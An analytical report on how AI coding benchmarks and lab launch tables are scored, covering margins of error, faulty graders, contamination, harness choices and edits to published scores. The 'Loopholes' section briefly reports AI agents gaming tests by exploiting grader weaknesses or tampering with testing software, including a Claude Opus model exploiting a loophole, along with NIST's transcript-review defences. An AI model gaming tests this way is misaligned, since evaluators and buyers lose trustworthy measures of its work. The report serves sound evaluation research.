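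A comparison of two models is more precise than either score alone, because both attempt the same tasks and the same tasks tend to be hard for both. The evaluator can subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and average the differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval for 100 tasks is about ±5 points, compared with about ±11 without this pairing.

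Opus 5.5's lead over Astra is well inside ±5 on version 1.1, and also on version 2.0 if that has about 100 tasks. Leading on both versions is slightly better evidence than leading on one, but even if the versions had no tasks in common, the average gap would be 2 points with an interval of about ±3.5. On these assumptions, a 2.7-point gap would fall outside the interval with about 330 tasks, and a 1.3-point gap with about 1,400. The top two places are best read as a tie. SWE-2 might also belong in the tie on version 1.1, since it is 4.6 points behind Opus. But on version 2.0, Opus leads Grok by 16.9 points, far more than chance is likely to explain.

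If someone cares only about these particular tasks, perhaps because they closely match a company's own work, the choice of tasks is no longer a source of error. The 1.5 points of noise in each model's score would still leave a margin of about ±4 points on the difference between them. Published intervals may cover only this noise. For example, the DeepSWE leaderboard gives an interval for run-to-run variation, according to Epoch AI.

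Reporting only the score from a model's best-scoring effort level adds a small upward bias. If a model has five equally good settings, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points from run-to-run noise, the highest of the five will by luck average 1.16 standard errors, or about 1.7 points, above the true value. That is more than the gap between Opus and Astra on version 1.1.

If two models both have five equally good settings, they get the same average boost, which cancels out when they are compared. A model with a single setting gets no boost, and one with two gets about 0.8 points. The boost is also smaller when one setting is clearly better than the others, because luck has less influence on which scores highest. An evaluator could remove the bias by using one batch of runs to choose the setting and a fresh batch to score it, though this takes more computation.

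### How the other coding benchmarks differ

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 all test agentic coding, but they use different kinds of tasks and different grading methods.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading | Main point to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 past repairs from 12 Python projects, each checked by three software developers | The project's own tests | The tasks and their solutions are public |
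| SWE-Bench Pro (Scale AI) | 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, collected automatically from project histories | Tests for the new feature and for existing functions | Auditors dispute how accurate the grader is |
| DeepSWE (Datacurve) | 113 newly written tasks from 91 projects in five languages | Hand-written checks of what the program does; four runs of each task | The number of tasks is small |
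| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs with detailed instructions, such as speeding up part of a Python library | Hidden tests, which for that job cover correctness and speed | The model has little to infer about what the user wants |

The Terminal-Bench task in the table is to rewrite part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, so that it gives the same answers at least 5,000 times faster. The problem is demanding, but the target is clear because the instructions state which features to include, which to leave out and how the hidden tests will evaluate the result. FrontierCode's logging task is much easier to program, and the difficulty is in knowing what the maintainer would accept. Cognition describes Terminal-Bench as a good test of pure intelligence and its own benchmark as a test of other skills too.

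SWE-2's results vary so much between benchmarks that the choice of benchmark matters more than the margin of error. Cognition reports that SWE-2 was 0.9 points behind Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 but 28.5 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4, where it scored 27.3% to Fable's 55.8%. SWE-2 came first on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 92.8%, ahead of Fable and Astra, but that version had become too easy to separate the leading models. A company could truthfully present SWE-2 as a match for Fable by choosing which tests to quote.

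### When the grader is wrong

A grader can pass a wrong solution, often because the tests don't cover enough, or fail a correct one. More runs won't correct either error, because a faulty test will usually give the same wrong result each time.

OpenAI examined the second kind when it decided to stop using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

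In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, read a particular kind of label in the code. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests were too broad. In one case, a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three faults, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested for all three. The remaining seven had other problems.

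OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they were more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. The 59.4% rate therefore can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. If solving those 82 requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

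An audit of problems that a model often fails is also a poor way to find overly lenient tests, because most of those would be in problems that models pass. Cognition cites experiments by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which high-scoring models often produced patches that human maintainers wouldn't have accepted.

Some models seemed to know more about the tasks than they had been told. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option introduced in a later version of Django. The hidden tests required that option, but the task description didn't spell it out. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark over 15 turns per task. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description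 for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number.

This is called contamination. In February 2026, contamination and the faulty tests led OpenAI to stop using SWE-bench Verified in its own launches and to advise other labs to do the same. OpenAI had something to gain from a change, because its best model had come only sixth in that month's official ranking. But it was also criticising its own work, and it published examples that others could check, including one that counted against its own model.

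OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. When it probed models for contamination, it found less on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the leading models' scores on its public tasks also rose quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited this benchmark too.

Datacurve also criticized SWE-Bench Pro. After reviewing some of the trials, it concluded that the grader had given the wrong verdict in about a third of them, VentureBeat reported. A trial is one attempt by a model, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's, which counts faulty problems. The error rate across the whole benchmark could be higher or lower.

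An error rate of that size would make models look more alike than they are. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 20% of correct solutions and wrongly passes 50% of incorrect ones. A model that solves 60% of tasks would be misgraded on 32% of them and score 68%. One that solves 80% would score 74%. The real gap of 20 points would shrink to 6, close to the margin of error for 100 tasks. The better model would still come first as long as the errors affected both models in the same way. If the tests happened to suit one model's coding style, the order could change.

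Datacurve, which competes with Scale AI to sell training data, published this criticism alongside DeepSWE, its own alternative to SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition was also comparing its own benchmark with competitors when it launched FrontierCode and claimed an 81% improvement over existing tests. In its summary, Cognition claims an 81% lower rate of wrongly passed solutions than on SWE-Bench Pro. Further down, it makes a different claim, of 81% fewer errors of both kinds than on "other leading benchmarks". Cognition doesn't state in the text how many attempts it analysed.

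Both companies have an interest, but that doesn't prove either of them wrong. CAIS, which has no competing coding test to sell, had also found that agents could look up solutions to SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Its finding supports the view that the benchmark had faults, but not any particular error rate. A firmer estimate would need a random sample of attempts, reviewed by people who didn't work for a rival and didn't know which model had written the code.

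DeepSWE has also had critics. *Auditing DeepSWE* discusses a reference solution that failed its own test, so either the solution or the test must be wrong. The audit also tested Datacurve's claim that its tasks are original by checking one task, and found no earlier version of it. It did not check the other 112, but Datacurve says its own search of the projects found no similar code.

### Loopholes and how evaluators look for them

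Agents can also pass a test without doing the work it is meant to measure. They may find a published solution, exploit a weakness in the grader or interfere with the testing software. Datacurve reported that one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models had exploited a benchmark loophole. NIST considers agent tests especially vulnerable, because the model can often run code and use the internet, and the designers can't foresee everything it might do with those tools.

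DeepSWE has some built-in defences. It gives agents no internet access, and the clean container keeps them from altering the grader. Datacurve also records each required test by name, so a test that an agent skips counts as missing rather than passed.

Other defences involve reading the transcript, the record of what the agent did. NIST has reviewer models search transcripts for signs of cheating, and its staff check what the models flag. NIST found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. Many of those flags are false alarms, since a different solution may also be a good one, but staff can use the false alarms to refine the criteria. A reviewer that is too lenient will miss some kinds of cheating altogether.

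Evaluators disagree about what should count as cheating. Programmers normally search the web and look through a project's history, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, argues that some tests should let agents do the same. FrontierCode permits internet use and penalises only searches judged unfair, while DeepSWE bans internet use entirely. Skill at finding existing answers could therefore raise an agent's score more on FrontierCode than on DeepSWE.

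## What do labs commission, and why?

A commissioned evaluation is a test that a lab asked an outsider to run, whether or not the lab paid. When the rows in a launch table are sorted by who wrote each test and who ran it, few can be shown to be commissioned. Labs still seem to be handing over more and more of the scoring because their launch posts now name outside evaluators so often.

### Four launch tables, row by row

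The table for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, has 40 rows. OpenAI wrote the tests in 15 of them: 13 that it labels or describes as its own, plus BrowseComp, a test of web research, and HealthBench Professional. Outsiders wrote 19, including Zapier's AutomationBench, Datacurve's DeepSWE and the three ARC-AGI tests. OpenAI doesn't make clear who wrote the other six, which are ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SRE-Bench, GeneBench Pro, LifeSciBench and a test of reading sheet music for string quartets.

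Outsiders ran far fewer tests than they wrote. Only three of Astra's scores, the two Artificial Analysis indexes and ARC-AGI-3, can be traced to an outside run. OpenAI presumably ran its own 15 tests, and its text or footnotes show that it ran five more (both FrontierCode rows, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench). For the remaining 17, there is only a general note that GPT models were tested in OpenAI's research environment or through its API, the connection that lets other software use a model. OpenAI probably ran these too, but an outsider could have run them through the API.

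The scores in the rivals' columns come from more mixed sources. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the benchmark's authors produced the Claude scores. On BenchCAD, a test of technical drawing, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its documents. One row can therefore combine scores from tests run by different groups.

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, before the boom in evaluation companies. Its main table covered ten tests, none of them written by Anthropic. Academics and non-profit institutes wrote six, including MMLU and GPQA. The other four came from rivals. OpenAI wrote GSM8K and HumanEval, and Google researchers led the work on MGSM and BIG-Bench Hard. Anthropic ran Claude on all ten itself.

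The October 2026 table for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lists 17 tests. Google DeepMind labels four of the scores as coming from Artificial Analysis or Vals AI. A fifth, for AutomationBench, has the note "Zapier", which could mean that Zapier wrote the test or ran it. None of the tests carries Google's name, though it is unclear who wrote six of them. Google has since released another model, Gemini 4 Neon.

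*Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes a 14-row table for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which launched on 9 November. The tests Vonk names include AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase and the Remote Labor Index, which gives models the kind of job a client would give a freelancer. He attributes every measurement to Anthropic.

| Launch | Rows | Lab wrote the test | Outsider wrote it | Author unclear | Outsider known to have run it |
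|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 40 | 15 | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | 17 | 0 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 14 | 0 known | At least 3 | Up to 11 | 0, according to Vonk |

The zero in the last row may be slightly too low, because a similar label on an earlier Anthropic table was wrong for at least one row. CodingFleet, a website that reviews coding models, reproduced ten rows from the June 2026 launch of Claude Fable 5 and marked them all "vendor-reported". But Artificial Analysis (2026) had produced one of those results, a rating of 1,932 on the office-work test GDPval-AA, after Anthropic "shared access with us ahead of public release". The AA-Briefcase row in the November table may have the same origin, because that test also rates models by comparing their work, and Artificial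 Analysis normally calculates the ratings.

On these counts, labs use more outside-run scores than in 2024, but these are still a minority (3 of OpenAI's 40 scores and 4 of Google's 17). Four tables from three companies can't establish a trend for the industry. Launch tables also omit some outside testing. OpenAI had GPT-4o tested on Arena under a codename before launching it in May 2024, so outside testing before a launch isn't new.

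The change in who writes the tests is clearer. Academics, non-profits and other labs wrote the tests in the Claude 3 table. In the 2026 tables, many of the test writers are companies with something to sell, such as Zapier, Cognition, Datacurve and Artificial Analysis. Labs have come to depend on commercial outsiders much more for writing the questions than for running the tests.

### From early access to launch day

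In one of the best-documented pre-release evaluations, METR tested how well Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, could do AI research. METR (2026) reports that the agreement was unpaid. METR had API access and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

METR's observations date from 23 September. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR signed off the final version. The summary came out on 9 November, the day of the launch. METR had tested an early snapshot, so its results may not match the finished model exactly.

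A right of reply normally lets the subject of a report respond to it. Anthropic could also change the wording, although METR could refuse to approve the result. METR disclosed this arrangement at the top of its summary, so readers can at least take it into account.

Evaluators give much less detail about capability scores. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 launched, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on the Intelligence Index with 64.9 and wrote that it had "supported Anthropic with pre-release evaluation". It used almost the same words for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. "Supported" could mean a paid service, a favour or early access in return for a launch-day article.

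Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that each evaluator chose whether to include the weaker model's answers or try to measure Fable alone. Artificial Analysis included them, and they made up roughly 8% of tasks on its index, mostly science questions. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) used the fallback setting that Anthropic calls "default", and the weaker models wrote about 4% of the output. The published score therefore measures Anthropic's product with its safeguards, which is what customers buy.

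Google has also given Artificial Analysis early access. Artificial Analysis (2025) covered Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the day Google launched it, with charts dated 17 November, so the firm must have finished the main tests before the public could use the model. It is less clear whether the firm had early access to the model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, DeepLearning.AI's report on that release, mentions in its headline that the model ranked first on the Intelligence Index. A score so soon after release is consistent with early access but doesn't prove it, because Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release.

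Artificial Analysis published *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) on 28 October, when only selected users had access to the model. Most readers could not check the ranking until Google opened access further.

Vals AI also tested Fable 5 quickly. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) has an entry dated 9 June, the day the model launched, that reports results on all its benchmarks. Vals AI may have had early access, or it may have run the tests that day.

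None of these accounts of the capability cases establishes whether the lab or the evaluator approached the other first, how long the lab had the scores before the public did, or whether the lab could have vetoed publication. The possibility of a veto matters most, because if evaluators publish pre-release results only when the lab is happy with them, launch-day scores will look better than the full set of results. If the model soon goes on sale, though, Artificial Analysis can buy access and publish a poor score anyway, so a veto would mainly delay bad news.

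### Which cases involve money?

None of the four launch tables contains a score for which a lab is known to have paid a fee.

| Case | What is known | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Pre-release evaluation under an agreement | None |
| Artificial Analysis on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Pre-release access | Not disclosed |
| Artificial Analysis on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon | Testing before general release | Not disclosed |
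| Artificial Analysis and Vals AI rows in the Gemini 4 Carbon table | Google quotes the scores | Not disclosed |
| Artificial Analysis rows in the Astra table | OpenAI quotes the scores | Not disclosed |
| ARC Prize's run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI quotes the score | Not disclosed |

One benchmark in the Astra table, FrontierMath, did receive lab funding. OpenAI paid for the problems to be written, but there is no sign that it paid for Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier.

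Arena's income shows that labs buy evaluations, but no row in these tables comes from Arena. The private evaluations labs pay for and the outside scores they publish at launch may be largely separate. The METR evaluation was commissioned in the sense used here, and the Fable ones probably were. There is no direct evidence for the much stronger claim that labs increasingly pay for their launch scores.

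### What the lab still decides

A lab that quotes an outside evaluator still chooses which results and rival models to show. OpenAI could have made a more flattering selection than it did. The Intelligence Index row in its table puts Astra fourth, behind three Claude models and only 0.3 points ahead of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of models in OpenAI's table favoured Astra. The table does not include Grok, and its only Google model is Gemini 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis had listed Grok 4.6 at 61 on 1 September, practically level with Astra's 61.2. The four other scores in that list match OpenAI's figures after rounding, so both sets almost certainly come from the same version of the index.

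The other Artificial Analysis row, the Coding Agent Index, has attracted more suspicion because OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell blank, while press reports said Fable 5.1 led that index. If OpenAI omitted an existing score, that would be a serious case of selective quotation.

The evidence for that is weak. Artificial Analysis' 1 September article on Fable 5.1 covered the Intelligence Index in detail but gave no Coding Agent Index score. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 9 September, gives both models a Coding Agent Index score of 62. But Astra scored 67.0 in OpenAI's table, and Opus 5's score fell from 68.1 to 60, so the 9 September article must use a later version of the index. It doesn't show that Fable 5.1 had a score on the version OpenAI quoted.

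Blank cells are also common in the Astra table, where Fable 5.1 has no score in 23 of the 40 rows. Its predecessor, Fable 5, has a score in six of those 23, including two of OpenAI's internal tests. This pattern would be expected if Fable 5.1 was too new for everyone to have finished testing it. In the row where Opus 5 scores 68.1 and Fable 5 scores 67.2, Astra is already third, so OpenAI could have hidden at most a drop to fourth by leaving Fable 5.1 blank.

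The timing of the launch made more difference. Within days, Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53. The update added Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra led Fable 5.1 by 59% to 52%, and a version of AutomationBench on which Astra came first. If OpenAI had launched Astra a week later, it could have quoted a tie for first place from the same firm. This is a reason to check an index's version number before comparing two launches.

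Carbon came first in all four rows that Google credits to Artificial Analysis or Vals AI, so a reader who trusted only the outside-run rows would have seen only wins. Two of the wins were narrow, by one point on the Artificial Analysis index and by 0.2 points on the Vals Index. Google left out Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, where Carbon came second with 59 to Opus 5.5's 62. It did print some losses in other rows. Carbon lost to Opus 5.5 on OSWorld, by 81.5% to 87.2%, and to Astra on the coding test FrontierSWE 2.

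Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 had gaps too. Vonk counted seven rows with a dash for Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the scores in the Fable column are from Mythos, which most customers can't use. Similarly, Anthropic's launch table in June reported Mythos 5's scores in the categories that Fable's safeguards restrict, according to LLM Stats.

The outside evaluations that labs control most are customers' private tests, which never reach the tables. A lab gives customers early access, they run their tests, and the lab publishes the comments it likes. Google's page for Gemini 4 has 12 of these comments, all favourable. In one, the file-storage company Box reports a 14% improvement in accuracy over Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's June launch post cited a finance benchmark from Hebbia, which makes AI tools for financial firms, and trading tests from the firm IMC.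 It introduced its customers' comments as "a selection". The tests may be good, because these companies know their own work well, but nobody outside can see the questions, and a lab is unlikely to quote a customer whose test went badly.

### Why labs want outside scores

Labs rarely explain why they use a particular evaluator, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they do. The most obvious motive is credibility. Vonk objected to the Fable 5.2 table because "the vendor holds the ruler", and buyers who agree will discount even a carefully produced score if the lab reports it itself. An outside firm can also test every rival in the same way. Google's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Artificial Analysis's figures for all five models, so Google avoids arguments about whether it set up Claude or Astra badly.

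Labs also gain credibility from individual evaluators. OpenAI's Astra post includes praise from Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose organisations' tests are in the table. Such praise probably reaches more readers than the footnotes do. It also makes the evaluators part of the publicity, which is awkward because their organisations are valuable to the lab for being separate from it.

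Labs also lack some kinds of expertise and data. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. It used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, so the model couldn't have seen the answers. Even a lab that hires biologists can't easily produce another company's experimental results. Labs face a milder version of this problem in finance, law and software maintenance. The need for outside expertise and data explains why labs use outsiders' tests, but not why they would let outsiders run them.

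Cost is a weaker explanation. A lab can easily afford to run a standard set of benchmarks, and it pays less than the public price to run its own model. Writing good tasks is expensive, but a lab can use public benchmarks for free. If labs were mainly trying to save money, they would run outsiders' tests in-house, as most rows suggest they already do.

### Does a refusal look bad?

Another argument is that labs have little choice, because once some submit their models to an outside test, buyers will assume that the others have something to hide. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of it in 1981.

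Suppose four labs have models that would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a trusted test, and buyers know the range of scores but not which lab has which. If nobody submits, buyers expect 60 from each model, so the lab with 90 gains by submitting. Buyers then expect 50 from the others, the average of the remaining three, so the lab with 70 submits too. The average of the last two is 40, so the lab with 50 also submits. Buyers then know that the last lab's model would score 30, even if that lab never submits it.

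The argument holds only if submitting is cheap, buyers notice who is missing, and everyone cares about the same test. The third condition is doubtful because there are dozens of benchmarks, and a lab can always find one that suits it. The argument also assumes that a lab can keep a score secret by staying silent, but an evaluator can buy access to a model on public sale and publish without permission. A lab that refuses early access to such a model can't avoid being scored, and it loses control of the timing and perhaps a launch-day headline.

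Anthropic's tables contain few outside-run scores, even though its model led a major outside index in June, which counts against the simple argument that leaving out such scores is a sign of weakness. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index on launch day, with Anthropic's cooperation, about five points ahead of the best model from any other lab. Yet the index appears neither in the text of Anthropic's launch post nor in the 12 rows of its table that CodingFleet and LLM Stats reproduced. Three months later, OpenAI published results from the same index with its own model in fourth place.

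Anthropic may not have needed to print the result, since Artificial Analysis was announcing it the same day. Anthropic also had other ways to impress buyers. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with demonstrations, such as a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the model completed in 30 hours. OpenAI's decision to include the row fits the signalling argument better. Readers could look up Astra's position themselves, so leaving it out would have gained OpenAI little and might have looked evasive. But one lab printing a bad result and another leaving out a good one don't establish a rule, and a launch post with few outside scores is poor evidence that a model is weak.

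The pressure to submit should be greatest for models that never go on general sale, because a lab can keep their scores secret by not publishing them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders couldn't independently evaluate Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users. Anthropic let METR examine the model's successor, Mythos 5.2, but METR was assessing how well it could do AI research, so buyers still had to rely on Anthropic for most of its benchmark scores.

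## How far do labs' own scores differ from outside ones?

Labs run most of the tests in their launch tables themselves, so buyers need to know how far to trust the results. One check is to compare a lab's score with an outsider's for the same model on the same test. On a hard multiple-choice exam, the two usually agree to within three points. On agentic coding they have differed by as much as 16 points, mostly because of differences in the harness. Labs' scores are also hard to compare with each other, because each lab has its own way of running a test and often changes it between models.

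### One benchmark, many settings

For years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks. They ran it differently, and Anthropic changed its settings with almost every release.

| Lab and model | Tasks | Attempts averaged | Tools and reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
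| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 500 | – | Planning tool dropped, reasoning off |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Apparently as for Claude 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI, o3-mini and later models | 477 | 4, where stated | Often not described |
| Google, Gemini 3 | 500, apparently | 10 | Command line, file tool and submit tool |

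Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks, and it calculated that doing the same on the official leaderboard would lower GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Leaving out 16 tasks could shift a score by at most 3.2 points, but models had already solved 11 of these 16 at least once, so they weren't unusually hard.

The number of attempts also has little effect, because averaging more attempts makes a score steadier without raising it. Suppose a model always passes or always fails 450 of the tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the other 50. A single run would typically land about 0.7 points from the model's true average, the mean of five runs about 0.3 points, and the mean of 25 about 0.1.

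Tools and reasoning are more likely to change the score itself. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with reasoning off and Opus 4.6 with it on, so a reader comparing the two scores can't tell how much of any difference comes from the newer model.

OpenAI made a bigger change on AIME, a school mathematics competition. For o1, it had the model answer each question 64 times and scored the most common answer. For o3, it used eight answers. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped voting and given the model tools instead. Voting can raise a score a great deal. A model that answers each question correctly 40% of the time will score 40% on single attempts, but if its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer will be the most common in nearly every set of 64.

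Labs often copy rivals' published scores instead of testing the rivals' models themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examines 40 technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. In only eight did the developers rerun every comparison model under one setup, as the French company Mistral did for its Mistral 7B model in 2023. Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party.

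Readers could correct for some of this if the labs published their settings. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders recorded 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers recorded 0.0%. The databases behind these figures may have lost some of the labs' details, but the outsiders' results went through the same databases with more of their details intact.

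### OpenAI's edits to the Astra launch post

OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that five metrics had changed by 5:20 p.m. OpenAI kept editing the post after that, and the last column below comes from a later version.

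| Metric | Model | First copy | Changed to | Later version |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
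| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

On the first afternoon, the changes to hallucination, mathematics and coding made Astra look better, while those to ExploitBench and HealthBench raised other models' scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concluded that the pattern "runs mostly one way". That was a fair reading at the time, but it doesn't fit the later version. OpenAI reversed the changes to hallucination, mathematics and ExploitBench. The remaining edits added 0.2 points to Astra's score on one test, and 1.5 and 1.9 points to the scores of two Anthropic models on another.

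OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its "best estimate of available model performance". OpenAI said the 11.5% for ExploitBench came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy for Sol. Separate research teams calculate the metrics and send them to a central team, which makes mix-ups between runs more likely.

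Chance could account for much of the change in the mathematics scores. The percentages fit a test of about 41 problems, on which a fall from 87.8% to 78% is four problems. Fable 5.1 scored 83% the day after the launch, two problems below its first and last scores. The hallucination rate is harder to judge because, as Anka Reuel, lead author of *Evaluation Cards*, and her Stanford colleague Mike Hardy pointed out, OpenAI's technical document for Astra doesn't give the number of test items. A drop from 4.2% to 2% could therefore be a handful of answers or hundreds.

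Reuel and Hardy also raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions to get a higher score. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists before the launch put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%, but the published post gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results list 98.6% as Astra's score at maximum effort and 99.9% as its score at the high setting, two steps below maximum. The change is consistent with benchmaxxing, but also with OpenAI's stated policy of reporting the best score at any effort, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one score with the other.

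Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, because the checkpoint and the settings are still changing. He wanted companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI's post has no such record, and outsiders could reconstruct the edits only from the archived copies.

In an earlier dispute, in 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model rather than the one it released. Meta denied inflating the results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini recounts. An outsider who tests the released model avoids this mismatch between versions.

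### One evaluator, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize ran both tests on games it hasn't published. The score depends on whether a model finishes and how many moves it needs compared with human players. The 62.7% run used maximum effort and cost $26,098, while the 99.9% run used high effort and cost $18,817.

In July 2026, before Astra was public, OpenAI investigated why the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on these games. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes, both in the standard harness.

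The first cause is that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. If a model worked out on move ten that a red block opens a door, on move eleven it could see its earlier moves and any short notes it had written, but not that reasoning. Unless it had written the rule down, it had to work it out again. The second cause is that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost the record of its early moves.

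The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, avoids both problems by keeping the private reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize found that, on games both harnesses solved, the second used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast, which explains how the higher-scoring run could also cost less.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from a second one, so the comparison changed both the model and the harness. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in the table, but by 55 when both use the standard harness. The other 37 points come from switching Astra to the second harness. The Next Web repeated the comparison with Sol without mentioning the harness, and corrected this within days.

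The improvement that the evidence supports, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. Nobody has published the matching comparison for the second harness. OpenAI did test Sol on the public games with the same two settings in July, and its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The public games seem to be easier, since Sol scored higher on them with the standard harness, so it would probably have scored below 38.3% on the unpublished games.

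The claim that Astra plays as efficiently as people also rests on results from the second harness. With that harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. The ARC Prize quotation in OpenAI's launch post includes the 96% figure but doesn't mention the harness.

#### Which harness is fairer?

ARC Prize argues for using the standard harness to compare companies. Every model gets the same minimal interface and all the information it needs, and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a sufficiently general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The standard harness also still separates good models from better ones. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the second harness even with reasoning switched off, which leaves almost no room to show differences between models.

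An identical interface can still favour some models. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning through a conversation, and a harness that removes it may lower their scores more than those of a model that habitually writes everything down. The standard harness partly measures how well a model works without its earlier reasoning, which its users would never remove.

OpenAI defends the other harness on the grounds that customers get these settings. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, both use them, and any developer can turn them on. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the settings weren't aimed at this benchmark. The July experiment also supports the explanation. Sol's score nearly tripled while it wrote about a sixth as much text, which suggests that preserved reasoning saves work as well as raising the score.

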